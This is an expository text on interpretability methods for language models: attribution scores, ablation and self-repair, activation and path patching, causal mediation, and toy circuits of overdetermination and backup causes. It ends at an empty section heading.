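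An input can get the same credit in two models even if a small change to it would affect their outputs in opposite ways. Suppose each model has a single input, x. As x goes from 0 to 2, the first model's output climbs steadily from 0 to 1, while the second's climbs from 0 to 2 and then falls back to 1. With a baseline of 0, completeness requires that x get a credit of 1 in both models at x = 2. But if these trends continue, increasing x slightly would raise the first model's output and lower the second's. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on suitably altered inputs.

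The theorem shows that complete scores can fail but doesn't establish how often, which later researchers have measured for attribution graphs. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72, so influence predicts the effects of removing features fairly well, at least over a few layers and with attention frozen. It is much less useful for choosing features that will produce a different answer.

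Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tested this with prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". They grouped and labeled features by how they responded to several related prompts. Then they suppressed the features for one state and amplified those for another, without freezing attention. Gemma-2-2B switched to the other state's capital in 72.8% of 2,450 pairs. It switched in 4.2% when they chose features by influence alone, with the same total influence, and in 0.7% when they chose features at random. These rates are best cases for all three methods, because the researchers searched for a steering strength that worked. The labels helped less in some other areas, such as painters, where only 18.9% of swaps succeeded.

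Friedman and Song got a more favorable result for influence when the aim was to suppress an answer. They compared the features that changed most after a factual edit with the features that had the most influence on the relevant answer, and patched the top 5% of each into the unedited model. The two sets lowered the old answer's logit by about the same amount (42.4 and 41.3). The features that changed most raised the new answer's logit more, by 10.0 compared with 5.9.

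These results fit the idea that contributions describe how the model produced its actual answer. Features that carried much of the influence on "Paris" are good ones to suppress if we want to make "Paris" less likely. To get "Rome" instead, it helps to know what a feature does on other prompts, which the contributions from one prompt don't show.

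## What question does ablation answer?

Ablation tests whether a component is necessary for a behavior when the rest of the network can respond to the ablation. It is the but-for test applied to part of a network. The result depends on what the investigator replaces the component with and how later components respond.

### What goes in the component's place

Oskin's *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no value that means "this component is missing". Later layers still read the residual stream, so every ablation has to put some value in place of the component's output.

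Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 when a statement in the prompt is true and 2 when it is false, and later layers use it to choose between answering "true" and "false". The common types of ablation would replace the 4 on a true statement with different values:

| Ablation | Replacement | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0 |
| Mean | The average over a set of reference prompts | 3 |
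| Resample | The activation on a randomly chosen prompt | 4 or 2 |
| Optimal | The constant that harms average performance least | Depends on how later layers respond |

Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 for true statements and 2 for false ones. Setting it to 0 removes this information but may also make later layers treat every statement as false, because 0 is even further from 4 than 2 is. Mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation, which favors neither answer. Resampling uses its activation on a randomly chosen statement. If the original statement is true, this either changes nothing or supplies the activation for a false statement, so researchers usually average over many draws.

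Wang and colleagues avoided zero ablation in the Mary-and-John task because later components may rely on an earlier one's average output as a constant. Mean ablation keeps that constant and removes only what varies across the reference prompts. Averaging over sentences from the task itself would preserve the information that a name was repeated, so Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names instead, one template at a time to preserve the grammar.

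Zero ablation also removes the part of a component's output that is the same on every prompt, which is sometimes what researchers want. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, used it to test whether a head is necessary at all, and treated the results only as evidence about the effect of removing a head completely.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, start from the more exact question of how well the model could have done on a task without a given component. They distinguish two ways that replacing a component's activation can do harm. Deletion removes information about the prompt, and spoofing supplies misleading information. If a head that normally carries "Mary" gets its activation from a sentence about Tom, later components lose "Mary" and also receive "Tom".

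Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones, on average over the task. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do better, because it must be either a constant or a random choice among constants, and a random choice can't beat the best constant on average. Li and Janson therefore attribute any extra harm from the other methods to spoofing. For the median head or MLP in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much harm as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. On this account, most of the harm that the usual methods measure comes from misleading the network.

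Optimal ablation measures how much performance on a task depends on variation in a component's output, so it can also miss a component's importance. If a head writes the same signal on every prompt in the task, such as "a name comes next", the best constant is that signal, and the head scores zero even if the model would fail without it. The method also needs a range of prompts, because on a single prompt the best constant is the component's actual activation.

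The choice of replacement can matter even more when investigators keep a few components and ablate everything else. When Oskin removed the components that a method had identified as necessary, zero, mean and resample ablation gave results within seven percentage points of each other. When he kept only those components, the model kept 33% of its predictions under zero ablation and 3% under resample ablation. Zero ablation scores higher partly because it also removes components that work against the answer, so the 33% is a poor measure of what the kept components can do by themselves.

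### Direct and total effects

Let M be the output measure, such as the logit difference, and let a′ be the replacement for activation a. Then:

total effect = M − (M after do(a := a′))

direct effect = M − (M after do(a := a′), with all later components held at their actual values)

Ablation measures a component's total effect. To measure its direct effect, we hold the later components at their original values, as a witness in Halpern's sense, so they can't compensate for the change. In McGrath and colleagues' data, early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect because they act through later layers. The last layers' effects were almost entirely direct, since few layers come after them.

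Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

self-repair = direct effect − total effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. In the three-component network from earlier, self-repair after setting a to zero is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. When a component helps the output directly, self-repair can also be negative, meaning that later components contribute less to the output after the ablation.

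### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found self-repair when they ablated all the name movers at once and the logit difference barely fell. They measured the remaining heads' direct effects again and selected the eight with the most influence, which they named backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of these heads had resembled name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had mostly copied "John".

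The backups matter a great deal once the name movers are ablated. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that ablating the three name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times the summed damage of ablating each head separately. They describe the backups as dormant until the name movers fail.

Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so would favor networks with backup components. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one often increased its contribution. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

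They also found a second kind of compensation. The late MLP layers that lower the leading token's logit lowered it less when an attention layer that had been promoting that token was ablated. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two kinds together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with two toy networks. In both, the output is y = x + f, and x normally equals u. In the first network, f is always −x, so x never influences y, which is always zero. In the second, f is zero while x has its normal value and becomes u when x changes. Normally x supplies the whole output, but if we ablate x by setting it to zero, f supplies the output instead and y stays at u. Ablating x has no total effect in either network, so we can't tell them apart by measuring the total effect.

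### A noisy process with several mechanisms

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair on ordinary text by ablating individual heads in several model families. They found it in many later heads, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes later components compensated for more than the head had contributed, so the prediction improved without it. They concluded that self-repair was "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation".

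One mechanism Rushing and Nanda identified is the final rescaling, which can partly compensate for a removed head without any other component taking over. It divides the stream by a measure of its overall size. A head that promotes the right token often points in the same direction as much of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller. The network then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. They estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they warn against treating the figure as precise.

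They also traced some of the compensation by late MLPs to individual neurons. Suppose a head adds x to a logit, and a later neuron reads the head's output and subtracts 0.7x. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. On a given token, a few neurons often did much of the compensating, but they differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens where self-repair was greatest.

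Rushing and Nanda also report that the backup name movers sometimes move names in ordinary text with nothing ablated, so they are not pure backups. They tentatively suggest that several heads can move the name, and that the earliest to do so produces a signal that the name has been moved. If so, ablating the earliest head also removes the signal, and a later head then moves the name, as it would without ablation whenever the signal was absent.

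They warn more generally that an ablation can put a network into a state that no prompt would produce. Training does not cover such states, so some apparent repair may be a side effect of the intervention. Zero ablation is especially risky because it can greatly change the size of the residual stream.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) that self-repair has a single explanation. They propose that the components that seem to compensate were already responding to the ablated component, often by opposing it. Ablation weakens the signal they respond to, so their opposition weakens too.

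An ordinary ablation compares only two states, the component intact and the component replaced, so it can't distinguish a backup that switches on from a component that responds gradually. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the signal. They asked four models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in a single fact. In each model, they identified one or two "core" neurons that accounted for much of the verdict. Replacing these neurons' activations with those from the paired statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right answer.

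For each pair, let a be the core neuron's activation on the statement and a′ its activation on the partner. Let m be the midpoint between them and Δ = a′ − a. The dose λ sets the neuron to

m − (λ/2)Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, a dose of 0 puts it at the midpoint, and a dose of −1 gives it the partner's activation. We can also turn this around to find the dose that any replacement value v delivers:

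λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

In the earlier example, the neuron is at 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so m is 3. For the true statement, Δ is −2, and setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −3, which pushes it well past its value on the false statement. For the false statement, Δ is 2, and zero gives a dose of 3, which exaggerates the existing signal. Mean ablation gives this pair a dose of 0. But if another pair's activations are 3.4 and 3.2, replacing 3.4 with the same mean of 3 gives a dose of −3. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, mean ablation gave doses with magnitudes as large as 5.1. Resampling from a matched set of true and false statements gives a dose near 1 or −1, depending on the draw.

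The same ablation perturbs the model by different amounts on different prompts, and the investigator usually doesn't know how much. This may explain why self-repair looks so noisy.

### The law

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how later parts of the network responded to each dose. They also dosed the core on the partner prompt, putting it the same distance from the midpoint on the other side. They studied neurons and other single directions in which heads and MLPs write to the stream. To find a direction's contribution E, they replaced its activation with its value on the partner prompt and recorded how far the preference for the right answer fell. E is positive when the direction supports the right answer and negative when it opposes it.

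They found that between doses of −1 and 1, the contribution roughly follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The "own" term is the direction's contribution when the core is at its midpoint. The slope γ measures how strongly the direction responds to the core's signal. A direction with a negative slope is called a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is called a relay.

For one Mistral neuron, own and γ are both about −0.4. According to the fitted line, the neuron lowers the model's preference for the right answer by 0.8 when the core is intact, by 0.4 when the core is at its midpoint and by almost nothing after a full swap. Its contribution rises by 0.4 between the first two cases because it lowers the preference by less. Someone who compared only those two cases might wrongly conclude that the neuron had started to increase that preference.

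Of the 81 directions downstream of the cores, 68 had slopes that differed reliably from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Seven other directions had slopes close to zero, and the remaining six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. The slopes also seem to reflect the networks' wiring, because a direction's slope tended to be steeper when its input weights lined up more closely with what the core writes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models.

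Ahmad and colleagues tested the straight line by fitting it at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measuring contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation in the new measurements, depending on the model. This counts against a backup that switches on abruptly within the range, because its contribution would stay flat and then jump. It doesn't show that the response is exactly straight, because joining the measured points on either side of each new dose gave about a quarter of the line's squared error, and a gentle curve gave about a sixth. The authors accept that their test shows a smooth response, not that a straight line fits better than every other smooth curve.

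### Back to Mary and John

They also tested the law on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, where other researchers had already chosen and classified the heads. The core was two of the three name movers, and ten of the other heads in the known circuit came late enough to respond to them. Seven of the ten followed the law, all as counterweights, including five backup name movers and the third name mover.

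The steepest slope, −0.886, belonged to a negative name mover, a kind of head that lowers the logits of the names it attends to. The next steepest was −0.127, for a backup name mover. Of the three heads that didn't follow the law, two hardly responded and one had a curved response. The curve became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled that negative name mover, which suggests that the curved head had been responding to the core largely through the negative name mover.

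### Was the compensation already there?

Removing only the core may not distinguish a counterweight from a dormant backup. Before the removal, a dormant backup was doing nothing, whereas the Mistral neuron was working against the answer. If most self-repair comes from counterweights, a small total effect may mean that the network was already counteracting the removed component, rather than that it had a backup ready.

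A negative slope alone doesn't establish this, though. Another Mistral neuron has an own term of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093. By the fitted line, it contributes almost nothing while the core is intact, 0.095 at the midpoint and about 0.19 after a full swap. Ahmad and colleagues count it as a counterweight, but it behaves like a backup that activates gradually. Its sensitivity to the core existed before the swap, but a backup needs that sensitivity too. The negative slopes of GPT-2's backup name movers therefore don't show that those heads were opposing "Mary" in the intact network.

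The study shows that many compensating components respond smoothly to the strength of a signal, and that some of them opposed it from the start. This doesn't establish its claim of a single explanation, because several mechanisms could produce that pattern, including the neurons Rushing and Nanda found that subtract part of what a head writes. The final rescaling of the stream seems to be a separate mechanism. It explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three directions Ahmad and colleagues checked, but they swapped activations, which doesn't shrink the stream the way deletion does. They accept that rescaling can contribute to self-repair after an ordinary ablation.

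They also chose the 81 directions for having output weights that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is therefore weak evidence about networks in general. They tested the four larger models on only one task and read the answer from a single token. Ahmad and colleagues add that their results don't rule out components that stay unresponsive until an ablation switches them on.

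The law also holds only for doses between −1 and 1, roughly the range of activations that the two prompts in a pair naturally produce. Beyond that range, responses level off. Ordinary ablations often fall outside it. In GPT-2 small, mean ablation did so on 8% of pairs for one of the core name movers and on 40% for the other. Swapping in the activation from the matched prompt avoids this problem because the dose is then −1 on every pair.

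## What question does patching between two prompts answer?

Activation patching tests whether a component carries the difference between two prompts that an investigator has chosen.

### Three runs

A language model usually continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". *PatchLens* (2026) explains that patching between these prompts takes three runs. In the first, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt and the investigator saves its activations. In the second, the model processes the Colosseum prompt and the investigator records the output. In the third, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the investigator replaces the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. If the output moves toward "Paris", the saved activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. The investigator repeats the third run for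 each layer, position or component of interest.

Suppose the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" is 4 on the Eiffel Tower prompt and −4 on the Colosseum prompt, and a patch raises it from −4 to −1. The patch has closed 3 of the 8 units between the two prompts. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, report this as a fraction, here 3/8 or 0.375. A score of 0 means the patch left the difference unchanged at −4, and a score of 1 means it raised the difference all the way to 4.

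### Necessary or sufficient

Researchers call the prompt whose behavior they want to explain the clean prompt, and the other one the corrupted prompt. They can patch in either direction. Noising runs the clean prompt and inserts an activation from the corrupted one. Denoising runs the corrupted prompt and inserts an activation from the clean one, as in the Eiffel Tower example. Let x be the clean prompt, x′ the corrupted prompt, M the output measure and h(x) the component's activation on x. Then:

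noising effect = M(x) − M(x with h := h(x′))

denoising effect = M(x′ with h := h(x)) − M(x′)

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe noising as a test of whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behavior, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it. They use two small circuits to show that these tests can identify different components. In both circuits, C reads from A and B and supplies the output. A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. C is an AND gate in the first circuit (1 only if A and B are both 1) and an OR gate in the second (1 if either is 1).

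| Circuit | Patched component | Noising effect | Denoising effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | A or B alone | 1 | 0 |
| AND | C | 1 | 1 |
| OR | A or B alone | 0 | 1 |
| OR | C | 1 | 1 |

Noising finds every part of the AND circuit, because losing either input turns C off. Denoising finds only C, because restoring one input leaves the other at 0. In the OR circuit, denoising finds every part and noising finds only C. Patching one component at a time in only one direction can therefore miss most of a circuit.

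A component that is sufficient to restore an answer may also depend on earlier steps. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together by promoting "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron's activation from the clean run is enough to bring back "Prize". But the head had already copied "Nobel" in that run. A late component's clean activation includes the effects of every earlier step that feeds into it, so denoising doesn't show that the component could restore the answer without those steps.

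### Indirect effects

Both kinds of patching come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin. The aspirin may itself affect the disease. To find the drug's indirect effect, we withhold the drug but give each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken if they were on the drug. To find its direct effect, we give the drug but keep each patient's aspirin at the amount they would have taken without the drug.

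Pearl's indirect effect becomes the denoising effect if we replace the drug with the clean prompt, the aspirin with a component's activation, and recovery with the output. Pearl notes that medical researchers can rarely measure the indirect effect for one person, because they would have to test the same patient both with and without the drug, but we can run the same network on both prompts.

Direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Suppose the drug and aspirin help only when taken together, as in the AND gate example. The direct effect (the drug without aspirin) and the indirect effect (aspirin without the drug) are then both zero, even though treated patients recover.

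Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the missing part the interaction, and show that it is exactly the gap between the two directions of patching:

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

The interaction is 1 for either input of the AND gate and −1 for either input of the OR gate. In a transformer it arises because patching one component leaves the rest of the residual stream on its original prompt, and later layers respond to the two together. If δ is the change in the component's output between the prompts and β is the change in everything that bypasses the component, then

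interaction = δᵀH̄β

where H̄ is the Hessian from the error formula for attribution patching, averaged over the combinations of old and new values. The interaction therefore vanishes if the component or its surroundings are the same on both prompts, or if later layers simply add their effects.

The difference between noising and denoising effects can be large in practice. Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 Mary-and-John prompts, each paired with a corrupted prompt containing three unrelated names. One name mover had a denoising effect of 2.575, the largest of any head, but a noising effect of only 0.294. Nine other heads help to detect that a name has occurred twice. All nine were among the top 26 heads when ranked by noising effect, but only one was when ranked by denoising effect. Restoring such a head's activation has little effect when the rest of the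 run contains no repeated name.

The sign of the interaction doesn't identify the type of circuit, though. It is positive for the heads that detect repetition, as it would be for an AND gate, but it is also positive for the negative name movers, which push the model toward the wrong answer.

The effects of single patches also don't predict the effect of patching many components at once. Noising the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and noising the other 118 lowered it by 1.44, but noising all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact, but they push the model toward the wrong name when the circuit is noised.

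Papers name these effects inconsistently. Robins and Greenland spoke of "pure" effects in 1992, and according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Pearl kept their definition of the direct effect but renamed it "natural". Vaidvanathan and colleagues use "pure indirect effect" for denoising and "natural indirect effect" for noising. Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, use "natural indirect effect" for what Robins and Greenland called the total indirect effect. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) uses "causal indirect effect" for denoising with an activation averaged over many clean prompts. Pearl's definition can fit either direction, depending on which prompt we take as the starting point. It is safer to check which prompt a paper runs and which prompt the inserted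 activation comes from than to rely on the name.

### What the second prompt leaves out

Patching is the most explicitly contrastive attribution method, because its contrast is text that anyone can read. Heimersheim and Nanda show how much the result depends on that text. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in", its activations reflect the landmark, the language and the fact that the sentence is about a location. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, and using an Italian version of the sentence shows where it represents the language. If one prompt asks for the Colosseum's city and the other for its country, patching finds the components that select which fact to recall.

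A component that does the same thing on both prompts scores zero, however much the answer depends on it. Patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel's country and one about Joe Biden's can find components that distinguish the two leaders, but not those that recognize a political leader or make the answer a country. A score of zero therefore doesn't show that a head is not involved in naming the country.

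The Mary-and-John task has the same problem, because a prompt with the names swapped still repeats one of them. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that, when noising GPT-2 small with unrelated names, one of the heads that detect repetition ranks second among all heads. That head would drop out of the top 26 with swapped names.

Using similar prompts involves a trade-off, because it makes the two directions of patching agree. The rank correlation between the directions was 0.919 with swapped names and 0.509 with unrelated ones, and the second figure fell to 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. The correlation was 0.996 on a task about matching verbs to their subjects, where only one word changes between singular and plural. Close agreement may mean only that the prompts differ very little. It can also come from an unrealistically simple network. Researchers often test patching methods on small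 transformers compiled from programs, and in 99 of 129 such models the interaction was essentially zero for every component and prompt pair.

Researchers can use more than one contrast to study the same behavior. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, studied what language models do when a program's comments or names disagree with its code. They wrote 45 short Python functions, each in three versions. In the first version, the words and the code agreed. The second changed the words, for example from "even" to "odd", and the third changed the code. The changes kept the number of tokens the same, so each position in one prompt had a counterpart in the other.

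The conflicts made four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters less accurate at predicting a program's output, and the models often followed the misleading words. Patching the residual stream in both directions showed where the difference between two versions lay. In early layers it was at the altered words or code, in middle layers at a few tokens in between, and in late layers at the end of the prompt. This locates the information that decides between two answers, but not everything the model needs to read a program, since most of that is the same in all three versions.

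### How early choices changed the results

In 2022 Meng and colleagues used random noise instead of a second real prompt. They added it to the token vectors for the name of a landmark or person, then looked for activations that restored the model's correct answer. Their results suggested that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in the MLPs of its early-middle layers.

Zhang and Nanda repeated this kind of experiment with 145 pairs of real prompts. With random noise, the effect of restoring the MLPs peaked clearly around layer 16. When they swapped in another subject instead, that peak was hardly noticeable. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. Part of the original peak also came from patching several neighboring layers together, which typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the single-layer effects.

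Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise disrupts how the network normally works as well as removing information. On the Mary-and-John task, the name movers normally put 58% of their attention on the right name. After a swap, they attended just as strongly to the other name. After noise, they split their attention, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the heads that normally direct the name movers brought the logit difference back to 1.04 after a swap but only to 0.49 after noise. They call this evidence tentative, but it is a good reason to prefer real prompts where they are available.

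The results also depended on which words they corrupted. When they changed the second "John", patching found at most one of the three name movers, whether they measured probability or logit difference. When they changed the two names at the start of the sentence instead, almost every variant of the method found all three.

Some output measures can't detect certain effects. A negative name mover lowers the probability of the right name, but in the corrupted run that probability was already only 3%. No patch could lower it by more than three percentage points, so one of the two negative name movers went undetected. The logit difference has no such floor, but Heimersheim and Nanda point out that it can be misleading in denoising. In the corrupted run, the wrong name has a much higher logit than the right one, so a patch that merely damages the model can narrow the gap and look like a partial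 recovery. They suggest checking the two names separately.

### Patching a single path

If patching component A changes the output, A may act through a later component B, or it may act directly while B takes A's output as input and boosts or partly cancels the effect. Ordinary patching can't distinguish these cases because it changes A's output for everything downstream. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced to trace the Mary-and-John circuit back from the logits, changes only what one later component receives from A. The direct effect measured in ablation studies is the special case in which only the final sum receives the new value.

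Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its result to the stream. Its output is

f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path from input to output. We can give each appearance its own label:

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

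To test the path that runs through both layers, we set x₃ to the second prompt and the other three to the first. This blocks one path precisely, but it requires two different values of f₀ in one calculation, which the network can never have when it runs normally.

The method can test a complete hypothesis about which paths matter. We patch every path that is unimportant under the hypothesis and measure how much the output changes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a well-known account of induction, in which a model completes "N" with "athan" after "Nathan" has appeared earlier in the text. In the simplest version, one head records which token came before each position, and a later head uses that record to find what followed the earlier "N". In a two-layer model, keeping only the paths in this version explained 28.2% of the later heads' effect, so it identified real paths but missed most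 of what those heads were doing. Adding paths by which first-layer heads pass along information about the token at the current position raised the figure to 48.6%.

### Testing a whole algorithm

Once we know which paths matter, we still have to find out what they compute. Suppose we think a model answers "1 + 2 + 3 =" by adding the first two numbers, storing the result in a certain component and then adding the third. We can replace that component's activation with its activation from "4 + 5 + 6 =". If we are right, the model should now add 9 and 3 and answer 12. Neither prompt has that answer, so breaking the model or copying the other prompt's output wouldn't produce it.

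Researchers call a patch between two prompts an interchange intervention. It is the basic test in the theory of causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues developed to decide when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated network. The investigator matches each variable in the algorithm with a part of the network, makes the same swap in both, and compares their answers over many pairs of prompts. This is much stricter than testing whether a component matters, because the algorithm has to predict the network's answer after each swap.

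A network can pass this test without implementing the algorithm. The output would also be 12 if the component stored 4 and 5 separately and a later layer added them. The network and the algorithm may also differ on untested prompts.

A related method, causal scrubbing, replaces activations that the hypothesis does count as important with others that it treats as interchangeable. Under the hypothesis in the "Nobel Peace" example, the head carries only the word "Nobel", so we can replace its output with its output from another phrase that begins with "Nobel", as Heimersheim and Nanda describe. If the model no longer predicts "Prize", the head was carrying something else as well.

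### The subspace illusion

An algorithm's variable may not match any whole head or MLP, since one component can carry several kinds of information. Researchers therefore often patch only one direction in a component's activation, or a subspace spanned by a few directions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that this can produce an "interpretability illusion", in which the patch changes the answer as expected but uses a direction the model doesn't normally use.

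Suppose a component's activation consists of two numbers, p and q. The value of p is 1 on the first prompt and −1 on the second, but later layers use only q, which is 0 on both. The component therefore doesn't contribute to the difference in the model's output between the two prompts, and patching the whole component doesn't change the output.

If we patch only the direction in which p and q increase equally, p + q changes from 1 to −1, its value on the second prompt, while p − q stays at 1. This makes p = 0 and q = −1. Later layers now receive a value of q that neither prompt produces, and the output changes. The patch uses the information in p to activate a pathway through q that was inactive on both prompts. An automatic search for directions that change the answer could easily pick this one.

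Makelov and colleagues reported such cases in the Mary-and-John task and in factual recall. They also reported a direction in the Mary-and-John task that they considered genuine. In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most people would find intuitive and desirable. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

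The reply is evidence against treating every such direction as a mistake, but the two-number example still shows that a successful patch isn't enough evidence on its own. Two more patches would expose the illusion in that example, because patching the whole component has no effect, and neither does patching q alone, the part that later layers read. Patching the whole component is less decisive in a real network, where other information in the component might cancel a genuine effect. Which pathway the patch uses may not matter to someone who only wants to control the model, but it matters for attribution, because a pathway that was dormant on both prompts can't explain why the model answered them differently.

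### Patching weights instead of activations

A component can score highly in activation patching because it forwards a signal that earlier layers computed. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, wanted to find the components whose own weights hold an ability. They compared a base model with a version of it that had received further training in following instructions. Both models have the same architecture, so a head or neuron in one has a counterpart in the other. Weight patching keeps the prompt fixed, copies one component's weights from the trained model into the base model and measures how much of the difference between the models this recovers:

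score = (S(base model with the new weights) − S(base model)) / (S(trained model) − S(base model))

S measures how closely the residual stream at a chosen layer and position lines up with a direction that represents having an instruction to follow. Sun and colleagues found this direction by averaging the difference in the trained model's activations between prompts with an instruction and the same prompts without it. They used this internal measure because following an instruction affects the whole response, and the logit of a single token can't capture that effect.

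They also patched activations from the trained model into the base model on the same prompt. The combined results suggested that weights in early layers create the signal, heads in the middle layers gather and route it, and later components turn it into a response. A middle-layer head whose weights had not changed would have a weight-patching score of zero, but it could still have a large activation-patching score because its activation in the trained model would reflect the new weights in earlier layers.

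Weight patching is a form of denoising, so it has the same difficulty with AND gates. If two components' new weights help only in combination, neither will score when patched alone. For this reason, Sun and colleagues call the components they find "candidates". There are also too many neurons to patch one by one, so they multiplied each neuron's change in weight by a gradient, as attribution patching does for activations. Because they compare two models rather than two prompts, a high score means that training changed a component in a way that helps the model register an instruction. It doesn't show whether the component explains why the model answers two prompts differently.

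## What do the methods report when a cause has a backup?

Attribution methods disagree most when an outcome has more than one possible cause. Three small circuits reproduce the philosophers' cases of overdetermination, preemption and double prevention:

Two sufficient causes: y = min(1, a + b), with a = b = 1

Backup: q = max(0, b − p) and y = p + q, with p = 1 and b = 0.8

Double prevention: r = max(0, 1 − 2j) and y = g − r, with g = j = 1

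The output y is 1 in every circuit. In the circuit with two sufficient causes, a and b are both active and either alone would produce the output, like two rocks hitting the bottle together. In the backup circuit, p supplies the whole output, and b would supply 0.8 if p were missing. In the double-prevention circuit, g supplies the output and j keeps r from canceling it, much as Billy's shot kept Enemy away from Suzy's bomber.

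The table gives every method's score with a baseline of zero. The witness row gives the score for ablating a component while holding q or r at its actual value, or b when the component is a. The restoring row gives the score for starting with every input at zero and bringing back one. Since min(1, a + b) isn't a plain sum, a's direct contribution is calculated with relevance propagation, which splits the output in proportion to the inputs.

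| Method | a (same for b), two sufficient causes | p, main cause | b, backup | g, supplies the output | j, blocks r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Direct contribution | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ablation | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablation with a witness | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Restoring it alone | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

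Integrated gradients and Shapley values disagree about the backup because they introduce the inputs differently. Integrated gradients raises p and b in proportion, so p stays larger than b, q stays at zero, and p gets all the credit. For the Shapley value, p raises the output by 1 if it is added before b and by 0.2 if it is added after, so its credit is the average, 0.6. In the double-prevention circuit, each method's credits add up to 2 rather than 1, because y is −1 when g and j are both zero.

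The direct contributions match Hall's notion of production, since a, p and g help produce the output while the idle backup and j do not. Ablation matches dependence, giving no credit to a, very little to p and full credit to j. Holding a witness fixed restores p's full effect but removes j's, because j acts only through r. An investigator who freezes later components to keep a backup from masking a cause will therefore also hide double prevention.

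Ablating components together reveals more than ablating them separately. Ablating a and b together lowers the output by 1, although ablating either alone does nothing. Ablating p and b together also lowers it by 1, which is five times the sum of their separate effects.

The two ablation scores for p don't prove that it has a backup, though. Suppose y = 0.8 + p + c, where c is always −0.8p. Ablating p lowers y by 0.2, or by 1 if c stays at its actual value, as in the backup circuit. But here c is a counterweight, which is the mechanism Ahmad and colleagues use to explain self-repair. The gradient distinguishes these two circuits because the counterweight responds to small changes in p and the backup doesn't. It is 0.2 with the counterweight and 1 with the backup.

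### The hiker and the boulder

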